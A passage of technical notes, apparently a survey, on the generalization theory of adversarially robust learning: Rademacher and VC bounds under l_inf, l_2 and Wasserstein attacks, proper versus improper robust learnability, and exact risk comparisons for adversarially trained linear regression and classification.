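Here the distance between two examples is the distance between the inputs, plus 1 if the labels differ. The Wasserstein distance appears because, in its dual form, $W_1(P,P_n)$ is the largest difference between the averages under $P$ and $P_n$ of any function with Lipschitz constant 1. If the data have a finite third moment, the expected excess risk is of order $n^{-1/2}$ for $d=1$, $n^{-1/2}\sqrt{\log n}$ for $d=2$, and $n^{-1/d}$ for $d\ge 3$.

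With squared cost and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the value of $L_c$ is 4 and the bound is $8\,W_1(P,P_n)$. For uniform data in ten dimensions, the bound is at least 2.2 with 50,000 examples, although the risk can never exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take more than $10^{18}$ examples. Learning might need fewer, since this is an upper bound.

Real images do not fill their pixel space, and for data with bounded support Kim and Kwon replace $d$ with a measure of intrinsic dimension. The rate becomes $n^{-1/k}$ for any $k$ greater than both 2 and that dimension. But even if images had an intrinsic dimension just below 20, halving the bound would take about a million times as much data.

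## Generalization under pointwise worst-case attacks

PGD training can leave a large robust generalization gap. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a residual network that reached about 96% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on the test images. Bounds based on the size of the weights can show whether the $\ell_\infty$ attack causes this gap, but the covering-number bounds can't, because their error term is the same for every attack model.

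### The attacked margin of a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weights $w$ is right about an input $x$ with label $y=\pm1$ when the margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive. As in the example of the 3s and 7s, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the margin after the attack is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle=y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

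An $\ell_2$ attacker subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ instead.

To compute the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions, give each of the $n$ training examples a random sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$ and see how closely the best function in the class can follow the signs. For attacked margins, this is

$$\tilde{\mathfrak R}=\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_w\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\big(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

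It bounds the robust error on new data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ in the class satisfies

$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\text{robust training loss at margin }\rho+\frac2\rho\,\tilde{\mathfrak R}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where the training loss is 1 for attacked margins below zero and falls linearly to 0 at $\rho$.

The sum in $\tilde{\mathfrak R}$ splits into a clean part and an attack part. The attack part is $-\varepsilon v\|w\|_1$, where $v$ is the average of the random signs and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$. When $v$ is positive, the best choice for this part alone is $w=0$. When $v$ is negative, it is the $w$ with the largest $\ell_1$ norm. The attack therefore adds at most

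$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt n}\,\max_w\|w\|_1$$

to the clean complexity. Yin and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended it to every $\ell_r$ attack and halved the constant. Both papers also prove lower bounds on $\tilde{\mathfrak R}$ that match up to a constant factor.

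Suppose the class contains all weights with $\|w\|_2\le\Lambda$. The largest $\ell_1$ norm is then $\Lambda\sqrt d$, which $w$ reaches when all its entries have the same size. If the limit is $\|w\|_1\le\Lambda$ instead, the largest $\ell_1$ norm is $\Lambda$ and the dimension drops out. For $d=3{,}072$, the attacker can lower the margin by the following amounts:

| Limit on the weights | Attack | Largest drop in margin |
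|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ norm at most $\Lambda$ | $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | $1.74\,\Lambda$ |
| $\ell_2$ norm at most $\Lambda$ | $\ell_2$, radius 0.5 | $0.5\,\Lambda$ |
| $\ell_1$ norm at most $\Lambda$ | $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | $0.031\,\Lambda$ |
| $\ell_1$ norm at most $\Lambda$ | $\ell_2$, radius 0.5 | $0.5\,\Lambda$ |

With $\ell_2$-bounded weights, the attack term is about 3.5 times as large for the $\ell_\infty$ attack as for the $\ell_2$ attack, and offsetting the difference takes 12 times as much data. Against these classifiers, the $\ell_\infty$ attack is as harmful as an $\ell_2$ attack with radius 1.74, whose ball contains the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball.

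With $\ell_1$-bounded weights the order reverses, and the $\ell_\infty$ attack becomes the cheaper one. (The two limits allow very different classifiers for the same $\Lambda$, so only rows with the same limit are comparable.)

For an $\ell_r$ attack and weights bounded in the $\ell_p$ norm, Awasthi and colleagues find the factor $\max(d^{\,1-1/r-1/p},1)$, which is independent of the dimension $d$ exactly when $1/r+1/p\ge1$. This requires $p=1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack and allows any $p$ up to 2 for an $\ell_2$ attack. They recommend choosing the regulariser's norm to meet this condition.

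### How much the square root explains

The clean complexity also contains a factor of $\sqrt d$, through the length of the inputs. With $\ell_2$-bounded weights, it is at most $\Lambda/\sqrt n$ times the root mean square length of the images. A CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 has length 27.7, so the bound on the clean part is $27.7\,\Lambda/\sqrt n$. The $\ell_\infty$ attack adds at most $0.87\,\Lambda/\sqrt n$, or about 3%, which is far too little to account for a drop from 96% to 47%.

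The attack term outgrows the clean term only if the dimension rises while the length of the inputs stays fixed. Yin and colleagues fixed the length in their main experiment on dimension. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images at three sizes (196, 784 and 3,136 pixels) and rescaled the brightness so that each image had the same Euclidean length at every size. The robust generalization gap grew with the number of pixels. But the largest images had half the original pixel values, so the same $\varepsilon$ was twice as large relative to those values. The result agrees with the formula but doesn't show that high-resolution images are harder to learn robustly.

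They also found that an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights narrowed the gap, both for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network under PGD. Narrowing the gap does not necessarily lower the robust test error, since a strong penalty also makes the training data harder to fit.

A more basic problem with reading $\tilde{\mathfrak R}$ as the generalization gap is that the attack lowers every example's margin by the same amount, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, in both the training data and new data. The average attacked margin therefore has the same generalization gap as the average clean margin in any dimension, even though the Rademacher complexity of the attacked margin contains the $\sqrt d$ term.

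Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound concerns the complexity, and argue that complexity tightly tracks the largest gap over a class. That is true after subtracting each function's mean, but the subtraction also removes the shift. With a nonlinear loss, the shift matters again because it changes where each example falls on the loss curve. Even then, its effect can't grow with $\sqrt d$ indefinitely. Under the loss above, all losses equal 1 once the shift exceeds every clean margin, so increasing the shift further has no effect.

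Chu reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure, the largest concave certificate over the class. By that measure, attacks on linear models add no complexity.

### Two Gaussian classes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a real gap in sample size. The two labels are equally common, and an input is $x=y\theta+\sigma g$, where $g$ is standard Gaussian noise. The unknown vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates typically have size about 1. The noise level is $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$, so each coordinate is very noisy in high dimension.

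The learner averages $y_ix_i$ over $n$ examples and uses the result, $\hat w$, as a linear classifier. Each coordinate of $\hat w$ is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

On clean data, one training example is enough. The score $\langle\hat w,x\rangle$ of a new input has a mean of about $d$, with the correct sign, and a standard deviation of about $\sigma\|\hat w\|_2\approx\sigma^2\sqrt d=c^2d$. Both are proportional to $d$, so the error rate depends only on $c$.

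The attacker subtracts $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_1$. With few examples the coordinates of $\hat w$ are mostly noise, with an average size of about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the attack removes about $0.8\,\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$ from a mean of $d$. For the mean to stay positive, the learner needs

$$n>0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2=0.64\,c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

When $d=3{,}072$, $c=0.6$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and every coordinate of $\theta$ is $\pm1$, training on one example gives a clean error of about 0.3% but a robust error of about 99%. Reducing the robust error below 1% takes 11 examples.

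A cleverer learner can't avoid the extra cost. Suppose nature draws $\theta$ from a standard Gaussian. After $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta$ has coordinates of typical size $\sqrt n/\sigma$ while $n$ is small, and the largest of them is about $\sqrt{2n\log d}/\sigma$. An attacker whose $\varepsilon$ exceeds this can subtract $y$ times the estimate from the input. To someone who has seen only the training data, what remains looks the same under both labels, so no classifier does better than guessing. Robust learning is therefore impossible until $n$ reaches about

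$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{2\log d}=\frac{c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{2\log d}$$

This matches the averaging learner up to the logarithm.

The learner needs this much data because the attacker can change every coordinate at once. Against an $\ell_2$ attacker with radius 0.5, one example in the same problem gives a robust error of about 0.5%. Against an $\ell_2$ attacker with radius $0.5\sqrt d\approx27.7$, whose ball contains the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the learner needs 18 examples.

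The gap also depends on the data and on the kind of classifier. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of these values undoes any $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon<1$. With this rounding, one example is again enough, but they show that linear classifiers without it need many more. Rounding is a natural defence on MNIST, whose digits are almost black and white, but it helps much less on colour photographs.

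### What norm-based bounds say about deep networks

For deep ReLU networks, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound. If the spectral norms of the weight matrices have a product of at most $r$, the complexity under an $\ell_\infty$ attack is at least a constant times

$$r\Big(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\Big)$$

where $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. The best clean bounds they cite depend on the dimension only through a logarithm and the lengths of the inputs. A class this large contains networks that are nearly linear, so it is no surprise that the $\sqrt d$ returns. The caveats about linear classifiers return with it. For CIFAR-10 images of length 27.7, the second term is 6% of the first.

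Upper bounds are harder to get because the attacked margin of a network has no simple formula. Awasthi and colleagues work directly with the robust loss of networks with one hidden layer. They show that for ReLU units the worst perturbation normally uses the full radius, so it lies on the surface of the ball. Their general bound multiplies a linear-style term by

$$1+\sqrt{d(h+1)\log36}$$

for $h$ hidden units. With $d=3{,}072$ and $h=100$, this is about 1,055. Even if the product of the norm bounds is 1 and the pixel values are at most 1, 50,000 examples leave a complexity bound of 4.9 against an $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\ell_1$-bounded weights. Getting it down to 0.1 would take about 120 million examples. The product $d(h+1)$ is roughly the number of weights, so this bound has the same weakness as counting them.

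Awasthi and colleagues also give a bound without this factor, which depends instead on how many different on-off patterns the hidden units have under the worst attacks on the training data. Under further assumptions, one of the two quantities in the bound is at most $h^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. They present this as a promising direction, but it has large gaps. The theorem excludes $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and the estimate grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, even though the problem should then reduce to ordinary learning.

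Another approach is to prove a generalization bound for a computable upper bound on the robust loss. Yin and colleagues do this for networks with one hidden layer, using a semidefinite relaxation, an easier convex problem whose value is never below the true worst case. If the first layer has a bounded $\ell_1$ norm, the attack adds a term to the generalization bound that doesn't depend explicitly on $d$. Awasthi and colleagues object that bounds on such substitutes may be of little use for understanding the original loss. Yin and colleagues' bound does hold for the true robust error, but its training term is large whenever the relaxation is loose.

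In his 2026 preprint, Chu removes width and depth from the comparison. An attack of radius $\varepsilon$ changes a network's output by at most $\varepsilon$ times the network's Lipschitz constant, so it changes the Rademacher complexity by no more than that. The Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' norms, so the bound depends on the architecture only through those norms.

But this bound does not contain $1/\sqrt n$, so more data never improves it. Chu's comparison with earlier bounds lets $\varepsilon$ shrink like $n^{-1/d}$. That suits a ball meant to cover sampling error, but an attacker's radius doesn't depend on how many images the defender has collected.

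His experiments suggest the opposite of the linear ones. He trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images against one-step attacks. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with width or depth, and it was larger with 196 pixels than with 3,136. One-step attacks measure the robustness of deep networks poorly, so this is weak evidence about the true robust gap, but it suggests that input dimension alone does not predict that gap.

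### Fitting whole balls takes more capacity

Fitting the training data robustly can require a richer class than fitting it without an attacker. The usual measure of richness for classifiers is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Gao and colleagues consider classes that can fit any $n$ points more than $2\delta$ apart, with any labels, and give the right label throughout an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\delta$ around each point. They prove that such a class has a VC dimension of at least order $nd$. Without the attacker, a four-layer network with a VC dimension of order $n\log n$ can fit any $n$ points.

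A short construction explains the factor $d$. Suppose $d$ inputs lie close to the origin, the $j$-th at distance $\delta/\sqrt d$ along axis $j$, and are split arbitrarily into two groups. Some hyperplane through the origin separates the groups. A ball of radius $\delta$ on each side, almost touching the hyperplane at the origin, looks like a half-space at this small scale and contains all the inputs on its side. A class that can give the two balls opposite labels can therefore produce any such split.

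Two training points are thus enough to produce every mixed labeling of $d$ inputs, and one ball produces the labelings in which all the inputs get the same label. Repeating the construction in $n/2$ places far apart gives $nd/2$ inputs that the class can label arbitrarily, which is about 77 million for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

Gao and colleagues say the theorem supports the observation that adversarial training needs larger networks. It supports the principle well, but it covers classes that can fit every arrangement of points with every labelling. Real labels follow patterns, and a simple class may fit them robustly. For example, a linear classifier has a VC dimension of only $d+1$, and it can be perfectly robust on data with a wide margin.

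The result also implies little about generalization. A class that can fit any $n$ points has a VC dimension of at least $n$ even without an attacker, so standard VC bounds from $n$ examples are already useless for it.

### When finite VC dimension is not enough

In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner can succeed by picking the member of the class with the fewest training errors. Under attack, this rule can fail. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that every class with finite VC dimension can still be learned robustly, but that some require an improper learner, which may output a function outside the class.

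The following example shows the difficulty. Suppose there are $3m$ images, all labelled 1, whose attack balls don't overlap. For each set $B$ of $m$ images, the class contains one classifier $h_B$. It outputs 1 everywhere except at one point in the ball around each image in $B$, where it outputs 0. No other classifier in the class outputs 0 at any of these points.

The VC dimension is at most 1, because labeling two inputs in all four ways would require two different classifiers that output 0 at the same input, and the class contains no such pair.

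Now choose $2m$ of the images at random and draw the data uniformly from them. The classifier whose errors all lie around the other $m$ images has no robust error. A proper learner with $m$ examples must also choose $m$ images to surround with vulnerable balls. At least half of the images it has not seen belong to the data, and the examples give no information about which ones. On average, at least $m/2$ of its vulnerable balls therefore surround images in the data, so its average robust error is at least 25%. This holds for every $m$, so no fixed sample size works for all such classes. Montasser and colleagues strengthen this result by constructing a single class on which every proper learner fails at every sample size.

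An improper learner succeeds here because it can output the function that always answers 1, which is perfectly robust. More generally, Montasser and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension is enough for improper robust learning, whatever alterations the attacker can make. Their learner takes a majority vote over classifiers that each fit a small subset of the data robustly. The sample size in their proof can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

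The covering-number bounds are consistent with this. Any two classifiers in this class differ by a full error at each private point, so a cover needs as many functions as the class has members, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to $m$.

Linear classifiers do not have this problem. Yin and colleagues report a result of Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) that an attack does not increase the VC dimension of these classifiers. The construction with private points requires classifiers that can be wrong only at isolated points, which is impossible for a half-space.

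### Attackers with a finite list of perturbations

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, restrict the attacker to $k$ possible versions of each input. A counting argument shows what this buys. With $n$ training examples there are only $nk$ inputs to consider. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension $v$ can label them in at most $(enk/v)^v$ ways. If the class can produce every pattern of robust errors on the $n$ examples, this number must be at least $2^n$, and so

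$$n\le v\log_2\!\Big(\frac{enk}{v}\Big)$$

The solution is $n\le15.4\,v$ for $k=1{,}000$ and $n\le26.1\,v$ for $k=1{,}000{,}000$. The robust errors thus have their own finite VC dimension, which grows only with $\log k$. Choosing the member of the class with the fewest robust training errors works again.

Some dependence on $\log k$ is unavoidable for proper learners. In the private-point example, each ball must contain one point for every set $B$ that includes its image, so $\log_2 k$ is about $2.75\,m$ for large $m$. A proper learner could not succeed there with only $m$ examples.

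An $\ell_\infty$ attack on a stored image also has finitely many possible outcomes. At radius 8/255, each 8-bit pixel value can take 17 values, unless it is near the end of its range. A CIFAR-10 image therefore has up to $k = 17^{3072}$ versions. The guarantee still holds, but it multiplies the VC dimension by $\log_2 k$, which is about 12,600 and grows in proportion to the input dimension.

More recent work on learning with tolerance relaxes the comparison instead of the attack. The learner only has to match the error that the best classifier in the class achieves under a slightly larger perturbation radius. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a learner for this setting whose sample size is linear in the VC dimension, without extra assumptions on the class. The learner is still improper, but its output is close to a classifier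 in the class.

### Averaging over perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) relax the worst-case requirement in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They draw perturbations at random and count an example as an error only if the classifier fails on more than a fraction $\rho$ of them. This solves the problem in the private-point example. A single point has probability zero under a continuous distribution over the ball, so every classifier in the class counts as robust and any proper learner succeeds.

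The difficulty returns if all the classifiers also answer 0 on a shared region that makes up exactly a fraction $\rho$ of every ball, and each private point is enlarged to a tiny region. The VC dimension is still at most 1, because all the classifiers agree on the shared region. But $h_B$ fails on slightly more than $\rho$ of each ball in $B$ and on exactly $\rho$ of every other ball. Since a ball counts as an error only when the failing fraction exceeds $\rho$, $h_B$ has a full error on each ball in $B$ and none on the others. A proper learner is again wrong at least 25% of the time on average.

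Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that a finite VC dimension is not sufficient for proper learning with this kind of threshold. They also prove a positive result for losses that rise gradually with the fraction of failures. With such losses, the tiny difference in the example increases the loss only slightly.

The general reason is that averaging over perturbations does not make a class better at fitting random signs. For any fixed draw of perturbations, the altered examples are $n$ inputs, and the class's VC dimension $v$ limits how well it can fit random signs on them. The best fit to the average over draws is no better than the average of the best fits to each draw. If the loss changes at most $L$ times as fast as the fraction of failures, the complexity is at most of order $L\sqrt{v/n}$. This bound does not depend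 on the size of the ball or the number of perturbations, but it grows with $L$ as the loss becomes steeper and closer to a threshold.

Probabilistic robustness is easier to learn than worst-case robustness, but it is a weaker guarantee. Random perturbations do far less damage than worst-case ones, so a model can pass a probabilistic test and still fail under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack.

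A Wasserstein budget does not make proper learning easier in the same way, because the attacker still chooses where each input goes. Suppose every private point is at distance $s$ from its image, and the attacker is penalised by $\gamma$ times the squared distance. The attacker still gains $1-\gamma s^2$ by reaching a private point. If $\gamma<1/s^2$, a proper learner with $m$ examples has an average penalised loss of at least $\tfrac14(1-\gamma s^2)$, while the best classifier in the class has zero penalised loss.

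## Exact comparison in linear models

Most results so far compare attack models through upper bounds, which may be loose. In a linear model, the attacker's best response has an explicit formula under both pointwise and distributional attacks, so the losses and the trained models can be compared directly.

### Two worst-case losses for regression

A linear regression model predicts a numerical target $y$ as $w^\top x$. Its residual on example $i$ is $r_i=y_i-w^\top x_i$, and its loss is the squared residual. The attacker may change the inputs but not the targets.

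Moving an input by a distance $t$ changes the residual by at most $t\|w\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value of $w^\top\delta$ over all $\delta$ of length 1. The attacker moves in the direction that makes the residual larger, so $|r_i|$ becomes $|r_i|+t\|w\|_*$. A pointwise attacker uses the full radius on every example, which gives

$$R_\infty(w)=\frac1n\sum_i\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2$$

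Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, state this formula for every norm.

A $W_2$ attacker chooses a distance $t_i$ for each example, subject to the mean of $t_i^2$ being at most $\varepsilon^2$. Root mean squares obey the triangle inequality, so the root mean square of $|r_i|+t_i\|w\|_*$ is at most that of $r_i$ plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The two sides are equal when $t_i$ is proportional to $|r_i|$. Hence

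$$R_2(w)=\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_i r_i^2}+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\Big)^2$$

Splitting an example's mass doesn't help the attacker, because the inequality also holds for averages over a transport plan. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) derives the Euclidean-distance case of the formula from strong duality.

Suppose two examples have residuals 0 and 2, and $\varepsilon\|w\|_*=1$. The pointwise attacker turns the residuals into 1 and 3, for a loss of $(1+9)/2=5$. The $W_2$ attacker uses its whole budget on the second example, because the squared loss rises faster where the residual is already large. This raises the second residual by $\sqrt2$, for a loss of $(2+\sqrt2)^2/2\approx5.83$.

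Expanding the two squares shows the size of the gap:

$$R_2(w)-R_\infty(w)=2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_i r_i^2}-\tfrac1n\sum_i|r_i|\Big)$$

The gap is zero when all residuals have the same size. $R_2$ is never more than twice $R_\infty$, and it comes close to that bound only when a few examples have nearly all the error. For Gaussian residuals, the mean size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times the root mean square, so $R_2$ exceeds $R_\infty$ by at most about 11%.

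Linear regression also avoids the main difficulty with WRM. With Euclidean distance, the attacker's penalised objective is strongly concave when $\gamma>\|w\|_2^2$. The multiplier that makes the dual bound tight is

$$\gamma=\|w\|_2^2+\frac{\|w\|_2}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_i r_i^2}$$

which is above that threshold at every radius unless the model fits the data exactly.

### Norm penalties and sparse weights

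Both losses equal the ordinary squared loss plus terms that grow with $\|w\|_*$, so both attacks act as regularisers. For the $W_2$ attack, minimising $R_2$ is the same as minimising its square root, which is the root mean square residual plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. With an $\ell_\infty$ ground norm, $\|w\|_*=\|w\|_1$, so this is the square-root Lasso, an established method for sparse regression.

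The $\ell_1$ norm produces sparse models because it grows at its full rate as soon as a weight moves away from zero. In the square-root Lasso, a weight stays at zero unless using that feature lowers the root mean square residual at a rate above $\varepsilon$. With a Euclidean ground norm, once some other weight is nonzero, a small new weight $w_j$ adds a penalty of order $w_j^2$, so almost any useful feature gets some weight. The same reasoning applies to the pointwise attack, so the ground norm determines whether the model is sparse.

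On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, Ribeiro and colleagues found that pointwise $\ell_\infty$ training gave almost the same sequence of models as the Lasso, which minimises the mean squared residual plus $\lambda\|w\|_1$. The match is exact, for example, when the targets are positive, the features are centred and the weights are small enough that every residual stays positive. The mean of $|r_i|$ is then the mean target, which doesn't depend on $w$. The attack therefore adds a fixed function of $\|w\|_*$ to the squared loss, and for some $\lambda$ the Lasso has the same solution. With a Euclidean ground norm, the same argument gives ridge regression, whose penalty is $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$.

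A good $\lambda$ for the Lasso is proportional to the noise level, which is usually unknown. In both attacked losses, the residuals multiply the norm, so the penalty adjusts to the noise automatically. For features of bounded size, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a prediction guarantee for pointwise $\ell_\infty$ training with a radius of order $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ that does not depend on the noise level. The square-root Lasso was designed to have this property, so $W_2$ training has it too. The $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ radius shrinks as the sample size grows, like the radii in Gao's generalization theorem.

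### Exact fits and zero weights

When there are more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly. The one with the smallest dual norm is the minimum-norm interpolator. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that pointwise training reaches it at every radius up to a positive threshold, whereas ridge regression approaches it only as the penalty goes to zero. A large enough radius makes all-zero weights optimal.

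The $W_2$ thresholds follow from the same calculation. In the table, $X$ is the matrix with one example per row, $y$ is the vector of targets, and $\hat\alpha$ is the vector $\alpha$ that maximizes $\alpha^\top y$ subject to $\|X^\top\alpha\|\le1$.

| | Pointwise | $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator is optimal up to | $\dfrac{1}{n\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty}$ | $\dfrac{1}{\sqrt n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_2}$ |
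| Zero weights are optimal from | $\dfrac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1}$ | $\dfrac{\|X^\top y\|}{\sqrt n\,\|y\|_2}$ |

Training against the $W_2$ attack fits the data exactly up to a larger radius than training against the pointwise attack, and gives zero weights from a smaller radius. Both differences arise because the two attacks raise the loss equally for an interpolator or for zero weights, while the $W_2$ attack raises it at least as much for any other model. So whenever either solution is optimal under the pointwise attack, it is also optimal under the $W_2$ attack.

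Suppose the inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the targets are 1 and 2, and distance is Euclidean. Pointwise training fits the data exactly up to a radius of 0.56, then shrinks the weights gradually until they reach zero at 0.75. $W_2$ training fits the data exactly up to 0.71, where the weights drop abruptly to zero.

### Logistic and hinge losses

For classification with labels $\pm1$, let $m_i=y_iw^\top x_i$ be the margin and $h(m_i)$ the loss, either the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ or the hinge loss $\max(0,1-m)$. The pointwise attacker again lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, which puts the norm inside the loss. A $W_1$ attacker puts it outside:

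$$\text{pointwise: }\;\frac1n\sum_i h\big(m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)\qquad\qquad W_1:\;\frac1n\sum_i h(m_i)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

The $W_1$ formula is exact under four conditions: the attacker can't change labels, inputs may be any vectors, the loss is convex in the margin, and its steepest slope is 1. Since the slope never exceeds 1, moving the data by an average distance of $\varepsilon$ raises the average loss by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The attacker can reach this bound by moving a tiny share of the probability mass very far to the wrong side of the decision boundary, where the slope is 1 or close to it. Le and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chu and co-authors for more general sufficient conditions.

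For two examples with margins 3 and 1 and $\varepsilon\|w\|_*=0.5$, the logistic loss is 0.18 without an attack, 0.28 under the pointwise attack and 0.68 under the $W_1$ attack. Moving 1% of the mass from margin 1 to margin $-49$ already raises the loss to 0.67. Such a move may be impossible on images, in which case the formula is only an upper bound. Attacks on the hinge loss need not be as extreme. In this example, the attacker achieves the full increase of 0.5 by moving the second example from margin 1 to margin 0.

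The position of the norm affects which weights are optimal. If some classifier separates the data with a margin above $\varepsilon$, scaling up its weights brings the pointwise logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite weights are optimal. The $W_1$ penalty keeps growing with the weights, so a finite optimum always exists. With the logistic loss, zero weights also become optimal under the $W_1$ penalty at half the radius that the pointwise attack needs.

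For $p>1$ these losses no longer reduce to an exact norm penalty, because moving a small share of the mass very far adds too much to the Wasserstein distance. Bai and colleagues' first-order formula still applies at small radii.

*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić et al., 2024) combines the two attacks. A $W_1$ attacker shifts the data distribution, then a pointwise attacker with radius $\alpha$ alters each input. With labels fixed, the norm appears both inside the loss, with weight $\alpha$, and outside it, with weight $\varepsilon$.

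### The cost in standard accuracy

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, studied how much of the clean accuracy lost in robust training would stay lost with unlimited data. They used inputs with independent standard Gaussian features and targets $y=w_0^\top x+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The attack is pointwise and can move each input by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$. They minimised the sum of the robust risk and $\lambda$ times the standard risk (the expected squared error on clean data), and varied $\lambda$ to trace the best achievable trade-off between the two risks.

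Mehrabi and colleagues did the same for the $W_2$ attack. In both cases the best model shrinks the true weights to $w_0/(1+\gamma)$, unless zero weights are better, and $\gamma$ solves

$$\gamma=\frac{\varepsilon^2+c\,\varepsilon A}{1+\lambda+c\,\varepsilon/A},\qquad A=\sqrt{\gamma^2+(1+\gamma)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{\|w_0\|_2^2}}$$

The only difference is the constant $c$, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for the pointwise attack and 1 for $W_2$. The value $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ is the ratio of the mean absolute residual to the root mean square residual, the same factor that separated the two losses above.

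With $\|w_0\|_2=\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the formulas give the following risks:

| Model | Standard risk | Pointwise robust risk | $W_2$ robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.00 | 2.05 | 2.25 |
| Best under the pointwise attack ($0.52\,w_0$) | 1.23 | 1.76 | 1.87 |
| Best under the $W_2$ attack ($0.42\,w_0$) | 1.33 | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| Zero weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Training against either attack trades standard accuracy for robustness, and the $W_2$ attack lowers standard accuracy more. Each model's robust risk under the other model's attack is within about 0.5% of the best possible, so the choice of training attack hardly affects robustness in this setting.

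The radius matters much more. In this example, zero weights minimise the robust risk once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.71 for $W_2$ and 0.89 for the pointwise attack. The $W_2$ threshold is $\|w_0\|_2/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\|w_0\|_2^2}$, which is always below 1. Mehrabi and colleagues plot several of their regression curves at $\varepsilon=1$, so with independent features the most robust model on those curves ignores its input.

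The comparison also covers correlated features. One example uses ten dimensions, with correlation $\rho^{|i-j|}$ between features $i$ and $j$. Every curve starts at the true weights $w_0$, where the standard risk is $\sigma^2$ and the robust risk is $(\sigma+\varepsilon\|w_0\|_2)^2$, regardless of $\rho$. At the robust end of the curves, both risks rise and then fall as $\rho$ increases.

A trade-off also appeared in their nonlinear test, a two-layer network with random first-layer weights that learns a quadratic function. Widening the network from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both risks but did not shorten the trade-off curve. The robust risk is a first-order approximation, so this evidence applies only to small radii.

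### When data are limited

Javanmard and colleagues then let the number of examples $n$ and the number of features $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio $n/d$. The standard and robust risks of the trained model converge to values that depend on the solution of a min-max problem in five scalar variables. Simulations with 1,000 features matched these predictions closely. As $n/d$ grows, pointwise training with a suitable radius reaches the optimal trade-off curve.

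Adversarial training can improve accuracy on clean data. When there are fewer examples than features, a small or moderate radius lowers the standard risk, as a regulariser would. With ten examples per feature, this benefit almost disappears, and the standard risk soon rises as the radius grows.

The standard risk also shows double descent. As $d/n$ increases, the risk rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit the data exactly, then falls. A larger attack radius moves the peak to a higher $d/n$. This is consistent with Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations with 60 examples, where the interpolation threshold rose with the number of features, so fitting the data exactly at a larger radius required more features.

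Later papers extended this kind of analysis from linear regression to binary classification (Taheri et al., 2022; Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) and to regression on random features (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022).

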